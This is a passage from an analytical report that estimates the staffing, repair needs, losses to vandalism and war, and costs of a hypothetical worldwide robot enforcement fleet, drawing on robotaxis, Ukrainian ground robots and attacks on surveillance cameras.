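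### Which civilian machines are fair comparisons

Factory robots are a poor guide to the reliability of police robots because they are bolted to the floor of a dry building, repeat the same movements and have technicians close by. A police drone that launches from a docking station is a better guide, at least for the small drones in the test fleets, because it works outdoors. However, it returns after each flight to the same shelter, where it can charge and a technician can find it. Security robots that patrol car parks and shopping centres work among the public, but on smooth ground, and their owners can withdraw them if there is trouble.

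Robotaxis are probably the best civilian comparison for a ground robot. They work in rain and dirt, carry strangers and share the street with people who can block or damage them. Waymo, which operates in several cities, had 3,000 robotaxis in February 2026, according to its *Advice, Not Control* (2026). Together they drove over four million miles a week, or about 190 miles a day each. At an average of 15 miles per hour, each car would have driven for almost 13 hours a day, or 53% of the time. Availability would be higher, because a car can be fit for duty without having a passenger. An availability of 60% therefore looks achievable for a machine with good depots and mostly cooperative surroundings.

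The cars also need human help. About 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time to advise cars in ambiguous situations, or one for every 43 vehicles. Covering 70 posts around the clock takes about 340 employees who each work 1,800 hours a year, or one for every nine cars. That excludes the depot workers who clean, charge and repair the vehicles.

Other companies may need more helpers. In March 2026, an investigation by Senator Edward Markey's office found a "stunning lack of transparency" about remote assistance and large differences in safety practices between companies. Police robots would probably also need more help than robotaxis, because they couldn't stop in the middle of an arrest and wait for advice, as a car often can when it meets a situation it can't handle.

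### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine's army uses ground robots in much harsher conditions than a police force normally faces. President Zelensky said they carried out more than 22,000 missions in the first quarter of 2026, the Polish defence site Portal Obronny reports. The defence ministry's monthly figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* add up to 24,543 for that quarter. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that monthly missions rose from 7,511 in January to 31,398 in October.

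The mission counts don't show how many robots broke down, and there seems to be no public failure rate for the whole fleet. A rough calculation suggests few of the robots stay in regular use for long. In the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, a soldier said his unit had used a single Termit, a tracked cargo robot, for 18 trips in a month. The trips took 88.5 hours, so the robot was out on them for about 12% of the month.

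At 18 missions each, about 420 robots could have carried out all of January's missions. Yet Ukrainian manufacturers delivered 15,000 ground robots to frontline units in 2025, according to Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*. Most of those robots must have been lost, broken, idle or used much less than that Termit. The army also uses some as bombs, which make only one trip.

Mud is one of the main causes of breakdowns. Repairers in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion say in 24 Канал's *Болото, оптоволокно та ще 70 тисяч на доробки* ("Mud, fibre optics and another 70,000 for modifications") that both wheeled and tracked robots get stuck in it, and that the motors of some models then burn out. Drones leave behind kilometres of optical fibre, which wraps around wheels and tracks. Frost can shorten a robot's range by about 30%. A robot may last anywhere from ten minutes to months. The battalion's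 first Termits ran from November until the end of March.

Tests do not reliably reveal these problems. A commander from the same battalion says in Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil* that many robots work well in trials but fail on their first real mission because their electronics overheat or their components are weak. Real routes are also longer than test routes. One manufacturer brought the Da Vinci Wolves a new battery that lasted 11 km in trials, but their average mission is about 20 km.

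A robot that stays in one place has an easier job but still needs regular maintenance. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) describes a robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a frontline position for 45 days and needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. A robot guarding a government building might need similar maintenance but less reloading.

### Recovery and repair at the front

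Somebody has to fetch a broken robot before anyone can repair it, and some of Ukraine's robots weigh about a tonne. A Ukrainian battalion recovered one by sending a larger robot to carry it, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian troops evacuated a damaged ground robot using another ROV*. A soldier still had to enter the danger zone to load the damaged robot, while electronic jammers and interceptor drones protected him.

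In the case Mukhina reports, two local cyclists stopped and pulled a robot out of the mud with a rope. A police robot on a paved street would get stuck less often, but passers-by in a hostile neighbourhood might dismantle it rather than help.

Ukraine does most repairs close to the front. According to the Modern War Institute, brigades have workshops of 10 to 12 people inside their drone battalions, and these can fix robots in hours instead of weeks. US bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan shipped broken robots back to manufacturers in Massachusetts. A Lithuanian volunteer organisation has developed a mobile workshop that costs about $36,000. It carries two technicians, welding equipment and a 3D printer, and can work for two days without support.

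Many of the damaged robots are worth repairing. Soldiers in the Khartiia brigade say about 90% of a disabled robot's components survive the hit, according to Fanatik's *Războiul din Ucraina, într-o nouă fază SF, după folosirea dronelor*, a Romanian summary of a Kyiv Post report. They sometimes get a robot back into service the same day.

The Da Vinci Wolves' repairers, however, sometimes strip two or three robots to restore one, because ordering parts takes too long. If only a tenth of the components failed, and different ones each time, one stripped robot would usually supply the parts to fix another. The need for several suggests that the same few parts, perhaps motors or control electronics, tend to fail in all of them. If so, a small stock of those parts could save many robots, because a workshop that strips three robots to restore a fourth returns only a quarter of its broken robots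 to duty.

The variety of models makes spares harder to supply. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* reports that soldiers estimate close to 200 are in use. The 93rd Brigade uses only ten and fits its own control board to all of them. Relying on one or two manufacturers would make repairs simpler still, but a missile strike on a factory or a missed delivery from China could then stop the supply of parts.

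Bureaucracy adds to the delays. One manufacturer says units find it harder to buy an extra battery than a whole new robot, because the battery needs several layers of military permission. The company also replaces wheels at its own expense so that units wait a week instead of a month. If every breakdown of the example robot needed such a part, the shorter wait alone would raise its availability from 20% to 42%.

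Skilled repairers are scarce too. In *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War* (Koval, 2026), an officer who founded a training school for ground robot crews says that nobody in Ukraine systematically trains engineers for the military, although every combat unit needs a workshop. The workshops need network engineers and radio technicians as well as mechanics and welders. People who have repaired cars or household appliances are especially useful, so a government could recruit from a large pool of civilians. It would have to start training them before the robots arrived.

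### The people behind unmanned fleets

The example robot breaks down 26 times a year and needs four hours of work each time, or about 105 hours a year. One technician can therefore look after 17 robots. The smallest test fleet would need 1.5 million technicians, the middle one 9.7 million and the largest 19 million.

Remote operators could be a much larger group. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that each additional drone in Ukraine generally requires another operator, and quotes a robotics executive's estimate that no more than 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that ground robots don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, because people still operate them from a distance. The robots' main benefit is that operators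 survive when a robot is destroyed.

The table shows how many operators the test fleets would need on the payroll if each person works 1,800 hours a year. The last row uses Waymo's ratio of one remote assistant on duty for every 43 vehicles in the fleet.

| Supervision | Smallest fleet | Middle fleet |
|---|---|---|
| One operator per robot on duty | 73 million | 485 million |
| One per 3 robots on duty | 24 million | 162 million |
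| One per 10 robots on duty | 7.3 million | 48 million |
| Waymo's ratio | 2.8 million | 19 million |

With one operator per robot, the smallest fleet would need almost three times as many people as the 25 million officers it replaces, because each robot works almost three times as many hours as the officer it replaces and needs an operator for all of them. Each operator would therefore have to supervise about three robots before the fleet saved any staff. At Waymo's ratio, the smallest fleet would need 4.3 million operators and technicians, about a sixth of the number of officers replaced.

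Russia's plans show how quickly a drone force can grow. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says Russia plans to expand its Unmanned Systems Forces from 101,000 to 165,500 soldiers (a 64% increase) by the end of 2026, Portal Obronny reports. Ukraine's defence ministry says Russia also plans to make more than 7 million first-person-view drones in 2026, 3 million (about 75%) more than in 2025.

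If both figures are right, the number of soldiers is growing almost as fast as the number of drones, so each person does not seem to be handling many more machines. But both figures come from Russia's opponent, and the drone figure is several times what Ukrainian intelligence itself estimates Russia produces. Most of these drones also fly only once, so the ratio of drones to soldiers is a poor guide to how many people a reusable robot needs.

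Russia has reportedly cut drone operators' training from three months to two. Such short training would make it easier for a ruler to replace operators who refused orders. Replacing repairers could take longer, because they need to know several trades and the particular robots they work on. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* concludes that an army can expand its use of ground robots only if it also trains more operators, technicians and planners.

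### When robots do the repairs

A ruler who wanted to avoid depending on technicians could use robots to maintain the fleet. Let m be the hours of upkeep, done by other robots, that each hour of robot work requires. The repair robots also break down, so upkeep takes a share m of all the hours that the fleet works, and 1 − m is left for enforcement. To do the same amount of police work, the fleet has to grow:

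**fleet including repair robots = enforcement robots ÷ (1 − m)**

| m | Increase | Smallest fleet | Middle fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 28 million | 184 million | 369 million |
| 0.3 | 43% | 36 million | 237 million | 474 million |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50 million | 332 million | 664 million |

At m = 1, the robots would spend all their time repairing one another.

The example robot needs four hours of a human technician's time for every 200 hours on duty, so m is 0.02 hours of work per hour on duty. If repair robots work at a sixth of human speed, roughly the speed assumed for searches and arrests in the test fleets, m rises to 0.12. Cleaning and battery changes can add just as much. If they take a person five minutes after every four-hour shift, they would take such a robot half an hour, which adds another 0.125. The total of about 0.25 would make the fleet a third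 larger. Values of m between 0.1 and 0.3 are therefore plausible for robots that are still slow with their hands.

A high m also makes the fleet fragile. Suppose riots damage so many robots that upkeep triples. If m is normally 0.1, the share of working hours left for enforcement falls from 90% to 70%. If m is normally 0.3, the share falls from 70% to 10%, unless the government postpones repairs and accepts more breakdowns later. A faulty software update could be worse, since it might disable the repair robots along with the machines they fix.

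Using robots as mechanics also does not shorten the wait for parts. With a one-week wait after every breakdown and an m of 0.3, the middle fleet would need about 336 million robots, slightly more than the largest test fleet.

Some upkeep is already automatic. Robots can return to a charging dock without help, and software can monitor a motor's temperature and warn of a fault before it fails. Repairs at the front in Ukraine are much harder to automate. Repairers in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion move motors from one damaged robot to another, and they say one model took nearly every size of spanner to dismantle. Workshops also make replacement parts, and they change the robots' radio frequencies and software when the enemy finds a new way to jam them.

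Modern War Institute proposes that soldiers try using small maintenance robots in workshops, with people still doing much of the work. If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, as Epoch AI's scenario assumes, they could presumably do most repairs too. Until then, a government could have robots handle charging and cleaning but would still need people for repairs.

### Swapping modules and throwing machines away

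Robots could do more of the repairs if designers built the machines from modules that come off in one piece. Suppose each robot consists of six modules, such as limbs and a battery pack, and a repair robot can replace one in ten minutes. The patrol robot can then return to duty while the faulty module goes to a clean, guarded depot with specialised tools, where repairs are much easier to automate than in the street.

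However, the government has to buy spare modules to use while faulty ones are at the depot. If every breakdown disables one module and the depot takes three weeks to return it, an average of 1.5 modules per robot are away at any time. That is a quarter of a robot, so the fleet needs 25% more hardware, including more of the scarce reducers. If the depot returns modules within a week, the extra hardware falls to about 8%.

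Throwing faulty modules away would avoid the depot but use up 26 modules per robot each year, enough to build more than four new robots. Throwing away the whole robot at every breakdown would mean building about 4.4 billion new robots a year for the middle fleet, compared with the 33 million that replace those worn out after five years.

Discarding robots at their first breakdown makes sense only if breakdowns are very rare. To keep this practice from more than doubling the need for replacements, robots would have to average about 26,000 working hours between failures, 130 times as long as in the example.

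Ukraine's soldiers repair even cheap ground robots. Khartiia's robots cost about $5,500 each, a small fraction of the price of a humanoid, but a dozen people in its workshop still spend their days rebuilding them. The Modern War Institute warns that without workshops near the front, units would treat robots as disposable and quickly run out of them.

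## Replacing machines lost to wear and attack

The test fleets assume a service life of five years and the example city assumed three, but nobody has run a large fleet of humanoids for long enough to know. An estimator can start instead from the number of working hours a machine is likely to survive:

**service life in years = working hours the machine survives ÷ hours it works in a year**

Round-the-clock use shortens a robot's service life. A robot that would last ten years working a police officer's 1,800 hours a year wears out in about three and a half years at the 5,250 hours a year assumed for the test fleets. To last five years at that pace, it has to survive 26,000 hours of work, which an officer would take almost 15 years to complete.

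### Batteries, gears and motors

A lithium-ion battery loses a little capacity every time it charges and discharges. Manufacturers usually give its cycle life as the number of full charges before it falls to 80% of its original capacity. Cycle life ranges from several hundred charges for some light batteries to several thousand for some heavier ones. A robot that works 5,250 hours a year on a four-hour battery goes through about 1,300 cycles annually.

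| Cycle life | How long a battery lasts | Batteries used in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.6 months | 13 |
| 1,000 | 9 months | 6.6 |
| 2,000 | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 4,000 | 3 years | 1.6 |

A depot can replace a worn battery, so the robot can stay in service. With 1.6 kWh batteries that last 2,000 cycles, the middle fleet would use up about 175 GWh of batteries a year. Epoch AI puts world battery output at 2,000 GWh a year, so the fleet would take about 9% of it. With 500-cycle batteries, the share would be 35%.

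The small drones wear out faster. A drone that flies for half an hour, charges for an hour and repeats this all year makes about 5,800 flights. A battery that survives 500 flights lasts a month. The drone spends 2,900 hours a year in the air. If its motors and frame survive 2,000 flight hours, which is an assumption, the middle fleet needs about 240 million new drones a year. That is more than the 100–200 million that Epoch AI considers achievable by the end of 2030. Drones that wait on a dock and fly only two hours a day would last almost three years, and the fleet would need about 60 million new ones a year.

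Ground robots depend more on their joints. Their electric motors usually have no brushes to wear down, so the bearings and gears tend to go first. In a strain wave gear, the weak point is usually the bearing inside the flexible part, and designers estimate its life with a standard formula:

**gear life = rated life × (rated torque ÷ average torque)³ × (rated speed ÷ average speed)**

A joint's life falls with the cube of its load, so a joint that carries 25% more than its rated load lasts about half as long. A robot that often lifts people or climbs stairs could therefore wear out much sooner than one that stands at a gate.

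Laifual Drive advertises a lifespan of 10,000 hours for its gears. At that rating, a joint that moves for a quarter of the robot's time on duty lasts 7.6 years, and one that moves for half of it lasts 3.8 years. A lifespan of five years is therefore plausible for a robot that mostly watches, and three years for one that is always walking.

Many bearing ratings, however, give the time by which a tenth of the units have failed. If the 10,000 hours is a rating of this kind, a humanoid with 22 gears has a 90% chance of at least one gear failure by then, and a quadruped with 12 has a 72% chance. Replacing one gear is an ordinary repair. But once most joints are nearly worn out, refitting them all costs a large part of the price of a new robot, because actuators make up about half the cost of its parts.

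### What attacks add

The table shows how many million new robots the middle fleet of 166 million would need each year, using the replacement formula N × (1/L + a).

| Service life | No attacks | 5% lost a year | 20% lost a year | Every robot lost once a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 55 | 64 | 89 | 221 |
| 5 years | 33 | 42 | 66 | 199 |
| 8 years | 21 | 29 | 54 | 187 |

If robots last five years, losing another 20% of the fleet to attacks each year doubles the number of replacements factories must build, from 33 million to 66 million a year. Durability matters less as attacks increase. Without attacks, extending a robot's life from three years to eight cuts replacements by more than 60%, but if people destroy the whole fleet once a year, it cuts them by only 15%. A government that expects a revolt would therefore do better to buy cheap robots than durable ones.

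As in the example city, the simple formula gives figures that are somewhat high. If attacks hit robots of every age equally and the survivors all last exactly L years, the careful count is:

**replacement output = N × a ÷ (1 − e^(−a × L))**

At five years this gives 53 million instead of 66 million for 20% losses, and 167 million instead of 199 million for 100%.

Attacks also reduce the number of robots that factories can sustain. If factories make 10 million new humanoids a year, all for enforcement, and each lasts five years, the simple formula gives a limit of 50 million robots without attacks. The limit falls to 25 million, the size of the smallest test fleet, when annual losses to attack equal 20% of the fleet, and to about 8 million when they equal 100%.

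Losses from a sudden wave of attacks are harder to absorb than the same losses spread over a year. Suppose a revolt destroys a tenth of the middle fleet, 16.6 million robots, in one month. If the factories can make 50% more robots than wear requires, the extra 16.6 million a year would take a full year to make up the loss. The government could keep that many robots in reserve, but at $30,000 each they would cost about $0.5 trillion, and their batteries would age in storage.

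### Losses in Ukraine

Counts of drone losses in Ukraine often combine drones meant to return with drones designed to fly only once. Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023) reports that a Ukrainian official in August 2023 put losses at 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, while RUSI had earlier estimated about 10,000 drones a month. The official's figure is about 1,300 a month, an eighth of RUSI's. Business Insider could not tell whether RUSI had overstated the losses or officials were playing them down, but much of the gap may come from counting different kinds of drones. Newsweek's *Ukraine Drone Shops Cranking Out UAV Bombers, Spycraft and Mine Detectors* (2023) notes that RUSI's total presumably includes one-way attack drones.

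The lower figure is a better guide for an enforcement fleet, whose drones are supposed to come back. But it can't be turned into an attrition rate because Ukraine has not published how many reconnaissance drones it had.

One-way drones count as ammunition because each is lost whether or not it reaches its target. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports another RUSI finding, that about one in ten strike drones reaches its target. An army therefore has to make about ten for each one that arrives.

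High losses are sustainable if production is higher. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine’s drones face an uphill struggle against Russian electronic warfare assets* described losses of around 2,000 drones a week as "unsustainable in the long term". That rate amounts to about 100,000 drones a year, or 2% of the number independent analysts expect Ukraine to make in 2026.

Jamming and other electronic warfare account for a large part of the losses. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* cites an analysis of Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones over two months by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. The loss rate can change quickly as each side adapts, so one month's rate is a poor forecast for the next. Accidents are hard to count separately, because an operator who loses contact with a drone may never learn whether it was jammed, was shot down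 or flew into a tree.

Evidence on ground robots is thinner. *Ground robots*, a personal compilation that can't count as firm evidence, says a typical Ukrainian cargo robot costs $15,000 to $20,000 and survives seven or eight missions. Its attrition rate then depends on how often it goes out:

**attrition rate = missions a year ÷ missions survived**

At one mission a week, the army has to replace each robot about seven times a year. At 18 missions a month, which one Termit made, it would have to replace each robot 29 times a year. That Termit made more than twice as many trips in the month as the compilation's typical robot survives, so conditions vary from unit to unit.

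UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026) counts missions up to 10 June. If robots survived 7.5 missions on average, those 50,000 missions destroyed about 6,700 robots. The compilation puts orders for the first half of 2026 at 25,000, so either the fleet was growing fast or many robots broke down or stood idle.

A worldwide police fleet would not spend all its time in conditions like these, but a small part of it in heavy fighting could account for much of the replacement total. If 2% of the middle fleet, or 3.3 million robots, were there and each machine lasted about five weeks, those robots would need 33 million replacements a year, as many as the whole fleet needs because of wear.

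### Cameras and robotaxis

Civil resistance destroys far fewer machines than war does. The best-documented cases involve cameras, because owners know how many they have and notice when one stops working.

London's Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) charges drivers of more polluting vehicles, which it identifies with cameras. Opponents attacked the cameras as the zone expanded to the whole city in August 2023. Police recorded 987 crimes against cameras from April to October that year, including 220 thefts, according to the BBC's *Ulez*. SW Londoner's *More than 4,500 ULEZ camera vandalisations since March 2023* reports that activists counted 4,536 acts of damage in about 14 months, on a network of 3,455 cameras.

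That is more than one attack per camera, yet the activists' own map showed only 636 cameras, or 18%, out of service in late April, so most of the damage must have been temporary or quickly repaired. The damage was also concentrated in a few places. Eight cameras in the borough of Hillingdon were each attacked 27 times, and more than half of the cameras in Kingston and Bromley were out of service, while Camden, Hackney and Tower Hamlets had no damaged cameras. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the zone, had said that vandalism would not stop the expansion (City AM, *ULEZ camera vandalism ‘will not stop’ London expansion*), and it went ahead on schedule.

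France had a larger wave of attacks, which began in July 2018, when the government lowered the speed limit on country roads, and grew with the yellow vest protests later that year. By December, 250 of the country's 3,275 speed cameras were beyond repair and 1,500 more no longer worked, according to The Independent's *Gilets jaunes protesters 'destroy over half of speed cameras' in France*. The government had to replace about 8% of its cameras but had lost the use of more than half. An estimate for robots should count the two groups separately, because only machines beyond repair need replacements from factories, while the rest reduce the number available for use.

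In the United States, opponents of surveillance have attacked number-plate readers, many of them made by Flock Safety. Houston's police department lost 74 Flock cameras to vandalism in 2026 up to 28 August, 36 of them in the last month of that period, according to ABC13's *Houston sees spike in Flock camera vandalism* (2026). Brown's *Flock cameras are getting mobbed* (2026) reports that Houston has nearly 4,000 Flock cameras. The police may own only some of these, in which case their loss rate is higher than the table below suggests. Vandals can also remove a small network entirely, as they did in Winona, Minnesota, which lost all eight of its readers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Americans are destroying license-plate cameras as surveillance backlash grows* (2026).

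Robotaxis are closer to police robots because they move among people. At least six Waymo cars were damaged, some beyond repair, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, the company told Fortune (2025). Electrek's *Several Waymo self-driving I-Pace electric cars set on fire in LA riots* reports at least five burned cars, perhaps 5% of Waymo's fleet in the city. The company then kept its cars out of downtown, according to 404 Media (2025), which stopped further losses there. A police force can't do this because it needs its robots where the protests are. Delivery and patrol robots would also be useful comparisons, but their operators do not seem to publish losses alongside fleet sizes.

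The next table converts these cases to yearly rates and applies each rate to the middle fleet with a five-year life.

| Case | Yearly rate | Replacement robots a year |
|---|---|---|
| Houston police cameras, vandalised | 3% | 38 million |
| Los Angeles robotaxis, one such weekend a year | 5% | 42 million |
| London cameras, stolen | 11% | 51 million |
| French speed cameras, beyond repair | 15% | 58 million |
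| London cameras, stolen or damaged | 49% | 114 million |
| Ukrainian cargo robots, one mission a week | 700% | 1.2 billion |

The row for stolen or damaged cameras in London counts every damaged camera as a total loss, so it is an upper limit on the replacements implied by the police figures. For robots, annual losses of 3–5% seem reasonable in places with scattered opposition, and 10–20% during a broad protest movement. The 20% used for the test fleets therefore represents losses in a bad year of civil unrest and doesn't cover war.

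Camera losses could overstate or understate how many robots would be lost to attack. Unlike a camera on a pole, a robot can leave or call another robot to help. But a robot also goes to confrontations, and people may hate a machine that arrests their neighbours more than one that fines them for speeding.

### What a loss costs each side

The cost-exchange ratio compares what the owner loses with what the attacker pays:

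**cost-exchange ratio = owner's cost per loss ÷ attacker's expected cost per attack**

The attacker's expected cost is the money and time spent on the attack, plus the chance of being caught multiplied by the cost of the punishment. A ratio above 1 means the attack costs the owner more than it costs the attacker.

When a machine is damaged, the work it misses can cost its owner more than the repair. *Dozens of France's new 'invincible' speed cameras have already been vandalised* (The Local, 2019) reports that France's road safety organisation estimated camera repairs at €60 million and lost fine revenue at €300 million. The Connexion's *France speed camera damage ‘cost €660m and death rise’* gives a later official total of €660 million for 2018 and 2019. According to The Local, the interior minister said that damaged cameras which could still measure speed recorded four times as many violations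 as before. A destroyed police robot would likewise leave some of its work undone until a replacement arrived.

Machines vary widely in price. Flock charges $350 to $800 to replace a damaged camera that has no protection plan, while five robotaxis lost in Los Angeles were worth about $600,000 together, according to Wccftech's *LA Protesters Just Destroyed Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars*. A London camera may cost up to £10,000. At that price, all the attacks counted by activists would have cost £45 million, but TfL says its total repair bill is far lower. It declines to publish the figure. According to a decision by the ICO, Britain's information regulator, TfL is concerned that releasing such data regularly would help motivated vandals.

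People who attacked London's cameras ran little risk of prosecution at first. Figures the Metropolitan Police released in 2024 show that six people had been arrested and proceeded against for damaging the cameras since 2019. Another request to the force mentions a spreadsheet with over 1,700 entries of reported interference, or about 280 for each person proceeded against.

Suppose a conviction costs the attacker the equivalent of £50,000 in fines, lost wages and time in prison, and each attack takes £50 of time and materials. The attacker's expected cost per attack is then about £230, and destroying a £10,000 camera costs the police more than 40 times as much. For the two costs to be equal, one attack in five would have to end in a conviction.

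The risk to attackers has since grown. In a single operation, police arrested eight people on suspicion of conspiracy and accused one of them of also threatening a repair team (Metropolitan Police, *Eight arrests for conspiracy to destroy ULEZ cameras*). In October 2026, a court sentenced a man to 15 years in prison for destroying one camera in 2023. The judge found that the offence had a "terrorism connection" (Metropolitan Police, *Man jailed for 15 years over ULEZ camera explosion*, 2026). If every conviction brought 15 years, and each year cost the attacker £50,000, the expected cost would be about £2,700 even at the old rate of prosecution, and the ratio would fall to about 4. Courts in a democracy are unlikely to treat ordinary vandalism this way, but those in a dictatorship might.

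In war, the cost ratio can favour either the side using robots or the side attacking them. Ukraine's drone forces estimate that they spend about $882 per confirmed strike on enemy personnel, according to UNITED24 Media, far less than the cost of losing a soldier. However, a ground robot worth $15,000 to $20,000 can be destroyed by attack drones that cost less than $1,000 each. Even if that takes five drones, the robot's owner loses three or four times as much as the attacker.

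The ratio also leaves out what the machine achieved before it was lost. War on the Rocks notes that losing a robot may be worthwhile if it has already carried a casualty to safety. A government might also accept losing a robot to defend its palace.

### Can cheap attacks exhaust the fleet?

A government can have thousands of times as much money as its opponents, so it can afford to replace machines for a long time even if each attack costs it 40 times as much as it costs the attacker. The supply of attackers limits these attacks more than money does, because each one needs somebody willing to risk prison.

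A simple model shows how many people it would take. Suppose each attack destroys one robot and carries a chance p of being caught, and attackers carry on until that happens. Each then destroys 1/p robots on average. If R new people take up attacks every year, losses settle at:

**robots destroyed a year = R ÷ p**

The table shows how many new attackers would be needed to destroy 20% of the middle fleet, or 33 million robots, every year.

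| Chance of being caught per attack | New attackers a year | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 280, as in London | 120,000 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 5% | 1.7 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| 20% | 6.6 million | 1 in 1,250 |
| 50% | 17 million | 1 in 500 |

At London's rate of prosecution, a tiny minority could double the need for replacements. At a 50% rate, doubling it would take a mass movement, and the government would have to arrest 17 million people a year, more than the roughly 11 million now in prison worldwide. The London row probably exaggerates the attackers' power, because a robot is harder to destroy than an unattended camera and many people would stop after one attack.

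Surveillance can raise p. Some of the American cameras photographed the people damaging them, and police used the images to identify suspects. *Young People Are Destroying 'Flock Safety Cameras' In Viral Trend*, from the magazine The Source, describes a Virginia man who faces 19 felony charges over 13 cameras destroyed in six months. One arrest per 13 cameras is a p of about 8%, although such figures leave out people the police never catch. 404 Media reports that authorities have also been monitoring social media accounts that oppose the cameras.

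Punishment can also raise or lower R, because fear of prison deters some people but arrests can win sympathy for the cause. When police in West Virginia arrested a man accused of destroying cameras, dozens of strangers offered him joking alibis on Facebook. Supporters of another defendant, in Tennessee, raised more than $13,000 for his legal costs. The number of vandalised cameras in Houston almost doubled in the month after those cases became known, but there was also a wave of online publicity at the time, so the arrests may have had little to do with it.

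Past waves of attacks have faded without showing whether punishment deters attackers. In London, recorded crimes of this kind fell by a third between September and October 2023, when police had made only five arrests. In France, damage to speed cameras had fallen almost to its 2016 level by 2022, according to the interior ministry's reply in *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars* (Lelouis, 2023). The yellow vest movement had died down by then, which probably explains more of the fall than fear of punishment does.

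Attacks can also weaken the surveillance meant to stop them. If half the cameras in a district are out and the chance of being caught falls by half, each attacker destroys twice as many machines on average before being arrested, so losses rise even if nobody new joins in. A government can prevent this spiral by replacing cameras quickly, so it should keep spares near the districts where opposition is strongest.

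The American campaign has achieved more through politics than through vandalism. At least 100 cities have switched off their cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies, according to *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026). Flock has about 120,000 cameras in some 6,000 communities, an average of about 20 each. If those 100 cities were typical, they took about 2,000 cameras out of use, 27 times as many as vandals damaged in Houston. People under a ruler they cannot vote out don't have this option, so more of them might attack the machines.

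## What share of the economy, today and when robots build robots

In a year of heavy unrest, the middle test fleet would cost about $4 trillion to run, or 3.5% of world GDP. That is 1.4 times what the world spends on its armed forces, a heavy but bearable burden. If robots eventually do most work, including building other robots, the economy could outgrow the fleet until running it takes only a small share of GDP. Whether that happens depends on how fast such an economy grows and on what rivals and opponents do with the same machines.

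### The yearly bill

As before, a robot's body costs $30,000 and lasts five years. The bill also needs some other assumptions:

- Each small drone costs $5,000 and flies two hours a day, so it lasts almost three years.
- Each robot relies on $14,000 of servers, which also last five years.
- Electricity, not counting what the robot factories use, costs 10 cents per kWh.
- Each robot needs 105 hours of repair a year at $30 an hour, plus $3,000 of parts. The figure for parts, a tenth of the robot's price, is a guess.
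- In a year of heavy unrest, people destroy 20% of the robots.

| $ trillion a year | 25 million | 166 million | 332 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing worn-out bodies | 0.15 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Replacing worn-out drones | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Replacing servers | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Electricity | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Repair | 0.15 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| **Total in a calm year** | **0.45** | **3.0** | **6.0** |
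| Replacing destroyed bodies | 0.15 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| **Total in a year of heavy unrest** | **0.6** | **4.0** | **8.0** |

Bodies are only a third of the cost in a calm year, so an estimate that counts only bodies is far too low. The row for destroyed bodies is somewhat high because it uses the simple replacement formula. The more careful count would reduce the middle fleet's total from $4.0 trillion to $3.6 trillion. The totals exclude the first purchase of bodies, drones and servers, which would cost about $8.2 trillion for the middle fleet.

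A robot costs about $18,000 to run in a calm year and $24,000 in a bad one. Each robot replaces about one officer, so the fleet saves money only where an officer costs more than a robot. Police in many poor countries earn far less, so a government there would pay extra for a force that can't refuse orders.

### Compared with GDP, armies and factories

The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm research institute that tracks arms and military budgets. That was 2.5% of world GDP, which implies a GDP of about $115 trillion. World manufacturing value added was $16.6 trillion in 2024, according to World Bank figures republished in Macrotrends' *World Manufacturing Output*.

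| Cost in a year of heavy unrest | 25 million | 166 million | 332 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world GDP | 0.5% | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Compared with world military spending | 21% | 138% | 277% |
| Share of manufacturing value added, at most | 3% | 19% | 37% |
| Cost per inhabitant | $72 | $480 | $960 |

The manufacturing row counts only the bodies, drones, server hardware and spare parts. Its figure is an upper limit because manufacturers earn only part of the price of these goods. If they earned 60% of the price, the middle fleet would take about 11% of manufacturing value added.

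SIPRI calculates that military spending came to $352 per person in 2025. The middle fleet would cost about the same in a calm year, $360 per person. It could do part of an army's work, since its density of 20 per 1,000 includes soldiers, but it would not replace warships or missiles. A government that also kept its armed forces could be paying for both.

The fleet would be less affordable in poor countries than world averages suggest, because robots cost about the same everywhere. In a country with a tenth of the world's average GDP per person, the middle fleet would cost about 22% of GDP in a calm year and 30% in a bad one, even if technicians there earned a tenth as much. A world government could subsidise poor countries, but a poor country's own ruler could probably afford only a much smaller fleet.

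### Which assumptions matter most

In the baseline, the middle fleet takes 3.5% of GDP in a year of heavy unrest, with 1 PFLOP/s of computing (a million billion operations per second) for each robot. The next table shows how that share changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cheaper case | Share of GDP | Dearer case | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per robot | 0.01 PFLOP/s | 3.0% | 100 PFLOP/s | 49% |
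| Price of a body | $10,000 | 2.0% | $300,000 | 23% |
| Work per hour, compared with an officer | the same | 1.2% | a tenth | 12% |
| Remote operators | none | 3.5% | one per 3 robots on duty | 11% |
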